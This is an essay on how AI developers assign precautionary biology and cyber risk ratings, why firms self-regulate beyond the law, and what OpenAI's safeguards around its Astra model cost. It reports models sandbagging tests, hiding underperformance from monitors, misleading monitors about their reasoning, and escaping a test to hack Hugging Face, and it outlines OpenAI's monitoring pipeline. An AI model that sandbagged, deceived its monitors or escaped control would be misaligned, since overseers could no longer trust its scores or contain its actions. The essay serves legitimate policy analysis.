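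The same numbers also show why a precautionary rating should be provisional. With a perfect test, the developer would use safeguards only on the one model in five that needs them, which would lower the average cost per model from 5 to 1. The test is therefore worth up to 4 units per model. Until the result arrives, though, keeping the safeguards on still costs less on average than removing them.

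The decision also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. If the company would bear only 10 of the 100 units and ignored the rest, its break-even point would be 50%, and a 20% chance would not justify the safeguards.

### Two biology ratings in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had applied them to a model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold but had shown some improvement on related tasks. Anthropic then decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the tests required it. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and it expected to need practice running them.

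Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who probed the model for dangerous behaviour told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had still not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that it did not. The company did rule out the need for its next level of protection, ASL-4.

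Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4 but under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold. The company was therefore still using its tests to decide which models needed stricter protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI argued in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together move a model past it even if none looked important alone.

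The test results were mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier OpenAI models but worse than the median expert. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested it on ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

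OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They were less worried about inexperienced users, who would still need practical skills and judgement. The system made errors that could set even a somewhat experienced person back by months. The experts thought the main threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

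Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision in Fortune (2025). He said the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

Later evidence has not confirmed either rating. The best test so far is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It ran between June and August 2025, around the time of both releases. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,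 with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

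Tests on a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Much of this benefit seems to have been lost in the laboratory. The models gave participants in the trial good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents in a task that required choosing them. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

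The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had crossed its threshold, but does not rule it out. So few people finished the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and a determined group might work for much longer than eight weeks. It is also unclear how large an improvement would count as "meaningful" or "significant" help.

More than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI was still uncertain. It concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra, a far more capable model, as High in biology, and said further laboratory studies might change that rating. Anthropic has also kept its ASL-3 protections. Ratings adopted temporarily because evidence was missing can last through several generations of models.

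### Two cybersecurity ratings in 2026

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws that matter in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a test and a cutoff.

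The tests were a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on small computer networks. Earlier models had each failed at least one test, so OpenAI could rule out a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, up from eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI called passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level.

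OpenAI had good reasons for that caution. The puzzles tested isolated skills, and web applications are only one kind of target. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to catch the model and were tidier than real ones, so the route of attack was easier to find. Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a harder test of planning and carrying out a multi-stage operation.

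OpenAI therefore did not know whether the model could automate an attack on a well-defended target. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite in public, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that rating. An outsider who heard only Altman's version would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

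No later test has shown whether GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's models improved quickly over the next six months, which suggests that the rating was early by months at most, but later models' abilities don't show what this one could do. OpenAI has since retired the puzzles and the web benchmark because newer models score too high for the results to be informative.

The uncertainty over Astra was much shorter. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this on expert opinion and a few days of preliminary internal tests. OpenAI had previously assessed its strongest models at the High level.

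OpenAI then gathered better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but the company suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from flaws that had become public after that data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. Specialists also tested Astra on well-protected software, where it found previously unknown flaws and developed working attacks. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, 25 days after its first announcement.

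Outside evidence supports the rating. On December 1, the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of tests on Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a simulated company network. The network's designers had put it through a security review and had not deliberately left a way in, but both versions found one and completed the test, the institute's hardest of this kind (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The later version succeeded in all 12 of its attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. The test also covered only one network, while the first half of OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems. The result is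 close to the second half, which concerns attacks planned and carried out from a broad goal.

Of the four ratings, only Astra's has been confirmed, probably largely because software attacks are easier to test than biological weapons. A tester can let a model attack a copy of real software and see within hours whether the attack works. In biology, the tester needs a harmless substitute for the weapon, a laboratory, dozens of volunteers and several weeks, and the result still applies only to the substitute. Precautionary ratings are therefore likely to last longer in fields where direct tests are harder to run.

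### Do these ratings reflect danger or weak tests?

Critics can object that the company chooses both the tests and the cutoffs, so a model may get a high rating because the tests were too easy or too crude, not because it is dangerous.

OpenAI's own reports give this objection some support. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, noted that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. On the test of laboratory know-how, OpenAI's models in July 2025 beat 63%, the 80th percentile of expert scores, but not the 80% that experts reached when their most common answers were combined, so whether the models had matched experts depended on which figure OpenAI used. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High level in cybersecurity because it was not consistent enough. Yet on the web benchmark, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, it scored 87% and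 GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges.

Some cutoffs are based almost entirely on expert opinion. OpenAI said it was difficult to set thresholds for three new tests of whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, and it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Tests also vary in quality. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that SecureBio's virology test is much more informative about real danger than two other common benchmarks, one based on textbook-like questions and the other on published information about general biology.

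The reply is that weak measurement is itself a reason for caution when the possible loss is large. In the numerical example, the developer adds safeguards because it cannot tell whether the probability is 20% or zero, and a better test might save it the expense. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI on these grounds for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. Some of the better tests also suggest risk, as the weak ones do. Astra scored 56% on SecureBio's virology questions, compared with 31% for an expert at about the 80th percentile.

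This reply is a convincing defence of the safeguards, but it does not make the rating a good measure of danger. "High" can mean that a company has seen a model do something dangerous, or only that it has no tests left that the model fails. Judging how dangerous the model is therefore requires reading the evidence behind the rating.

The company's control over tests and cutoffs is more worrying when the rating is low. If a cutoff is too hard to reach, the company may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, whereas a cutoff that is too easy to reach leads to unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI used its new biology tests to conclude that Astra was below the Critical level. If that conclusion is wrong, it could do more harm than a false alarm, and OpenAI said it expected to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learned more.

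Low scores may also become less trustworthy. They rule out an ability only if the model was trying to do well, and a model might deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry, even when the test gave it no explicit goal that would explain it. OpenAI then instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, and OpenAI's monitors missed most cases. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging if the model attempted it. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did so unprompted, but the precautionary rule depends on being able to trust a low score.

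Uncertain ratings may also fail to persuade other companies to take precautions, as Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The company had hoped that thresholds would give the whole industry a clear signal to act, but it described a "zone of ambiguity" instead. A company can decide to protect its own model because of a 20% chance that it is dangerous, but rivals who put the chance at 2% have no reason to follow.

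## What does a company gain by asking more of itself than the law does?

In the earlier numerical example, a developer would bear only a tenth of the expected loss of 20 units. Spending 5 units on safeguards would therefore save it only 2, so a high rating leaves it 3 units worse off. Developers give precautionary ratings anyway, so they must either care about harm to other people or get something in return worth at least 3 units.

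Economists have asked the same question about companies that pollute less than the law allows. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, wrote that a sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection seems "strange, if not downright suspicious". For AI developers there are six main explanations, which predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Leaders and staff believe the danger is real | Costly precautions even where outsiders can't see them |
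| Protection against lawsuits | Well-documented care, and cautious wording in any document that binds the company |
| Trust of customers, insurers, investors and recruits | Visible rules, strictest on the risks these groups worry about |
| Heading off or shaping regulation | Rules just strict enough to weaken the case for a law, or support for a law that resembles them |
| Raising rivals' costs | Support for laws that the company already satisfies and its rivals do not |
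| Publicity | Prominent ratings that cost little |

### Belief in the danger

Employees of AI companies know things about their models that legislators do not. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The Axios report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

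The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree with them. But their fears are unlikely to be marketing, because some also criticised their employers. They told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The report is therefore good evidence that many employees believe the danger is real, but it raises doubts about the executives who approve the ratings.

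There is some evidence that leaders act out of belief as well. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Few customers would have noticed if it had skipped the delay.

The companies' beliefs also help explain which risks they chose. Both have thresholds for the automation of AI research, which few customers would think to ask about. Their beliefs explain less well why Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

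### Lawsuits and trust

If a model contributed to a disaster, the victims might sue the developer for negligence. Having followed a safety framework would help the developer show that it took reasonable care, but having broken it would help the victims.

Chemical companies faced a similar choice. In 1989 their US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety rules that went beyond the law. Public opinion of the industry was falling, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers write their own thresholds. In the programme's first decade, the association did not expel any company for failing to meet the requirements.

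*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to join, which fits the explanation based on trust. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox had predicted this partly because such companies had more to fear from lawsuits and could use membership to argue that they followed accepted practice. But these companies also had the most to learn from other members, so the result doesn't show that they joined because of lawsuits.

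Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That control makes the estimate depend on the few companies that joined or left during the period, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, so it may have hidden a real effect. Their published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

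The same programme seems to have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership made accidents 69% less likely, though a different method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Members may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, an AI developer has stronger private reasons to protect its model weights from thieves than to stop a customer from using the model to attack someone else.

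The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but this did not obviously help. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents. King still considers impartial checks necessary, but argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes also rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of a law.

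Members of the AI industry's own association appear to keep voluntary commitments better than non-members. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, took the top six places. However, Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had published about themselves, so the scores may reflect openness more than care. For example, 11 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, but some of them may have kept their precautions secret.

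The companies' documents partly fit the lawsuit explanation. SB 53 exposes a large developer to financial penalties if it breaks its published framework, so a cautious company would keep its most specific commitments out of that document. OpenAI's compliance framework omits the automatic halt to development that its voluntary framework contains. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate, and says the policy reflects best practice even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. But a company concerned mainly with lawsuits would probably not publish the stricter document or announce that its model might be dangerous, because plaintiffs can cite such warnings against it.

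Trust could be worth more to a developer than legal protection. One company's accident can damage its whole industry, and Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm decreased among chemical companies after they set up a body to regulate themselves. Investors can also reward restraint. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) found that US companies saw a lasting rise in their share prices when they announced plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and that they did then cut them. A high risk rating is harder for investors to interpret than a climate pledge, because it reveals both a new danger and the protection against it.

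Some groups probably reward a company more than others do for exceeding legal requirements. Malhotra (2019) notes evidence that consumers care about price and give little attention to corporate responsibility. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems has more reason to care, since it would suffer some of the harm if something went wrong. Insurers could use a safety framework to decide what to charge a developer, but it is unclear whether any insurer charges less for a strict one.

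The most important benefit may be in hiring and keeping staff. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, companies keep part of the value created when they let socially responsible employees correct social harms. The employees who spoke to Axios fit this description, and a developer that lost them would struggle to replace their expertise. So even an executive who thought the danger was exaggerated might approve a strict policy to keep them.

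### Forestalling a law

A company can also use strict rules to influence what the law will require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, analysed this in a model with polluting companies and consumers who might campaign for regulation. The model has three stages:

1. The companies decide how much pollution to prevent voluntarily.
2. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a stricter rule. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the result determines the rule.
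3. The companies compete in the market and bear the cost of both the voluntary and the compulsory measures.

The companies work out in advance how consumers will respond. Consumers will not campaign if

U(*v*) ≥ U(*v* + *r*) − *c*

Here *v* is the amount of voluntary pollution control, *r* is the extra amount that a campaign would make compulsory, U is the value of the total to a consumer, and *c* is the consumer's cost of organising and lobbying. The companies choose the smallest *v* that satisfies the condition, if this costs them less than fighting the campaign.

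Suppose a law would be worth 10 units to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. They would gain 6 units by campaigning, so voluntary measures worth 6 would be enough to stop them. If a campaign cost 8 units, measures worth 2 would be enough. If it cost 10 or more, consumers would never campaign and the companies would not need to do anything. (This example ignores the fact that voluntary measures also change what a campaign would achieve.) If a campaign is very cheap, preventing it may require more than the companies are willing to spend, so they do nothing voluntarily because they prefer to fight.

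A single company has less reason than a whole industry to forestall a law, because its rivals would also benefit without contributing. Companies that cannot coordinate will therefore forestall fewer laws.

Maxwell and colleagues also found conditions under which consumers do not lose when companies forestall a law. Voluntary measures increase the total protection that a campaign would achieve, so if consumers still decide not to campaign, they must be better off with what they have. This result assumes that companies cannot reverse their voluntary measures, for example because they have built them into a factory. AI developers can rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general duty to stop, so the result offers the public little reassurance about AI.

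To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues studied emissions of 17 toxic chemicals across US states between 1987 and 1992. Emissions fell by 40% although the chemicals were unregulated at the time. States where more people belonged to two large conservation groups had lower emissions per dollar of industrial output. The researchers treated membership as a measure of how likely regulation was. But members could also have boycotted companies or embarrassed them in the press, so the data do not show that companies feared regulation in particular.

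Later research supports the basic idea. The Clean Power Plan, a US rule on emissions from power stations, never took effect, but *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) reports that it still prompted companies to act on climate change. The research measured this by whether some of the world's largest companies chose to disclose their emissions. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), a theoretical study, also found that a company facing an active regulator regulates itself to forestall public rules.

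It is less clear that the strategy works. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found in experiments with voters, activists and government officials that modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict environmental rules. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. In simulations Malhotra describes, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company adopted weak measures, and 4% when every company adopted strong ones.

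*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports much weaker effects. Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, using real campaigns by large companies. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's measures against insecticides that harm bees increased support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about these measures were more likely to think that companies were already solving the problem, but they thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide action, they found a drop of less than 2 points, if any.

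Both sets of results suggest that one unusually strict AI developer is unlikely to persuade the public that a law is unnecessary. The commitments that twenty companies eventually made after the Seoul summit would be more likely to persuade people, even though they require less of each company. These experiments provide little evidence about direct lobbying, where a company might use its own policy to show legislators an example of a workable rule.

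### Anthropic, OpenAI and the state laws

Voluntary rules and laws can be hard to tell apart. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* shows that companies' climate targets often mirror goals that governments have already set. AI companies, by contrast, adopted safety frameworks two years before California made them compulsory.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, shortly before the governor signed it. It argued that competition might lead developers to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes unless the law required disclosure from all of them. A company that only wanted to forestall regulation would have argued that its own policy made a law unnecessary. Anthropic also wanted later laws to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and to let regulators update the rules. Letting regulators update the rules would reduce the company's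 control over what the law requires of it.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits the idea of shaping regulation much better. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the vetoed SB 1047. When it published its compliance framework, it asked Congress for federal standards that were similarly "flexible" and "lightweight". This is close to what de Bettignies and Robinson predict in their model, where companies sometimes lobby for poor rules and then profit from behaving better than those rules require. But a company that sincerely feared the danger might also support a light law if it thought a strict one would fail.

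OpenAI's position has changed more. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company opposed SB 53 before the bill became law. By June 2026, it supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which would require audits but was not yet law, in its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. Once a comprehensive federal framework exists, OpenAI wants it to override state laws on the same risks. Developers would then face compulsory federal testing, which no state requires, but states could no longer raise the legal minimum on their own.

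That summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have learned from the hack that the law was too narrow. It may also have expected legislators to respond anyway and wanted to influence what they wrote.

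OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the group's aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, September 2026) contrasts OpenAI's work on state laws with Brockman's funding of a group that wants to override them. An executive's donations are weaker evidence of a company's aims than its official policy, but they make that policy harder to take at face value.

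Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported binding laws, so the simple theory that they want to forestall regulation fits neither company, at least since mid-2026 in OpenAI's case. The theory that they want to shape regulation fits almost everything they have done, but this is also a weakness, because supporting almost any law can count as an attempt to shape the rules. The best evidence against the theory would be a company supporting a rule that it did not already meet and would find expensive. Anthropic's request for rules that regulators can update and OpenAI's support for audits come closest, but neither has yet cost the company much.

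### Raising rivals' costs

A law that requires what a company already does costs that company little but may force its rivals to change. Anthropic described SB 53 as creating "a level playing field", which a sceptic could read as a wish to impose its own costs on everyone else. Those costs would differ widely between companies. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13% when scoring companies on their White House commitments.

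However, SB 53 is a poor way to hurt competitors. Anthropic welcomed the law's exemptions for smaller companies, although a company trying to keep newcomers out would want them to bear the full cost. Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published safety frameworks. Large developers with vague frameworks, such as xAI, would have to change the most, but even they would mainly have to write more documents. A law that required expensive safeguards or tests could hurt rivals much more, so this motive deserves closer attention when a company proposes such a law.

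The explanation that companies want to burden their rivals also depends on a law that requires the same precautions from everyone, or at least on customers who start to expect them. Without either, a company that rates its own model as dangerous raises only its own costs. The wish to burden rivals can therefore help explain what a company lobbies for, but not why it adds safeguards that nobody else has to match.

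### Publicity

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release without special protection is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. Sceptics therefore suspect that high ratings are a form of advertising. Their suspicion has some support, because Sam Altman's announcement about GPT-5.3-Codex was more definite than OpenAI's system card.

The best test of whether developers give high ratings to get attention is whether the burden of a high rating outweighs the value of the attention. Companies have much less burdensome ways to show that a model is powerful. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The company did not have to declare the model dangerous to get attention for it. A high rating commits the developer to expensive safeguards, and OpenAI's rating of Astra also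 disrupted work inside the company. These burdens last as long as the safeguards stay in place (more than a year for Anthropic's ASL-3 protections), whereas public attention soon fades.

Publicity is a particularly weak explanation for the biology ratings. Most customers have no use for a model that can troubleshoot virus experiments, and the safeguards can get in the way of the few scientists who would use one. Anthropic also passed up the chance to issue a second warning when it left Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections. Publicity is a more plausible explanation in cybersecurity, where companies will pay for a model that can find flaws in software.

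Publicity could still be an additional benefit. In the numerical example, publicity worth only 3 units would change the decision, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the real gap is. Publicity can also influence how a company announces a rating even if it played no part in the decision, as may have happened with Altman's statement.

### Explanations that fit the same evidence

The evidence counts against the explanations that developers adopt strict rules only to avoid regulation and that high risk ratings are only advertising. It is not enough to distinguish between several of the other explanations.

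Executives who share their employees' fears will adopt strict rules, but those who don't may adopt the same rules to keep employees from leaving. The Axios report does not establish which is happening, because its sources have firsthand knowledge of the employees' beliefs but not of the executives' motives.

A company could also endorse SB 53 because it fears the danger, wants convenient rules, or wants to burden its rivals. Anthropic's endorsement contains arguments that fit all three motives. It is just as hard to tell whether a company is seeking protection from lawsuits or the trust of customers, since a careful public record helps with both.

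The motives can also add up. If keeping employees, reassuring customers and influencing legislators were each worth one unit to the developer, together they would cover the missing 3 units. The company would then have no single reason for its strictness, and it might drop the safeguards if any one benefit disappeared.

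## What does a high rating cost the developer, and do developers keep their own rules?

A company's reasons for being strict matter most when being strict hurts its business. The best-documented example is OpenAI's handling of Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's voluntary framework requires safeguards during such a model's development, whereas California's SB 53 never requires a developer to stop work. OpenAI stopped part of its work in August 2026 and released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced that the model might be Critical.

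### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI imposed the first restrictions before the rating. Immediately after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each type of work separately before letting that work resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. OpenAI counted these runs among its riskiest work because they can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

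After OpenAI's August 7 announcement about Astra, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, much of the work on Astra was still on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure computing environments, with safety research given priority. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. It had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

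OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, confirmed Astra's rating on September 1 and released the model two days later. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it confirmed the rating. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so that part of the delay mainly affected those versions.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI has not published the cost in dollars. It said in August that the new security standards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The most specific figure it gave was for monitoring, which works in several steps:

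1. Small detectors read the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, larger automated systems examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. They look for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern.
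4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The estimate excludes the computing that updates a model's weights during training, so the 20% is not a share of OpenAI's total computing. The percentage varied a lot between types of work.

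OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model can use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". That cost grows as customers use Astra with tools more, whereas a two-week pause is a one-time cost.

A high rating also restricts customers. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

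Stricter safeguards also block some legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt defensive security work and even long tasks that seemed unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before continuing, while tasks running through OpenAI's interface for software developers would stop. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more inconvenience at launch than it wanted in the long run.

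The pause may also have helped OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI later said the pause had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Outsiders can't easily estimate that cost, because it depends on how many customers would have bought Astra earlier and what OpenAI would have learned from the delayed runs.

### How much of this did the rating cause?

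OpenAI tightened its rules for two reasons at about the same time, so it would be wrong to count every cost as a cost of the rating. Its own accounts allow a rough separation:

| Measure | Date | Cause, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on research runs with code execution or internet tools | Immediately after the July incident | The incident |
| Two-week stop to reinforcement learning | After the incident | Mainly the incident, though accounts differ |
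| Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | In place by August 18 | No single cause |
| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools | From August 7 | The possible Critical rating |
| Strictest isolation for Astra and other cyber work | In place by August 18 | The possible Critical rating |
| Hold on the largest training run | Until August 28 | No single cause |
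| Limited access to advanced cyber functions | From release | Astra's cyber abilities |

The cause of the two-week pause is the hardest to establish. In August, OpenAI cited both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. In September, it said it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. Yet according to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

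OpenAI would probably have paid for much of the security work even if it had never rated Astra. The 20% figure for monitoring also covers training and tests of models as capable as Sol, so it doesn't measure what the rating alone added. The burdens that most clearly come from the rating are the additional monitoring of Astra, the strictest isolation and the limits on cyber access.

The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's earlier precautions. OpenAI had mainly monitored employees' use of frontier models and the largest training runs, but not all training and research in which models used tools. A company can follow its written rules and still leave dangerous work unprotected if the rules, or the way it applies them, don't cover that work.

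### The model OpenAI did not release

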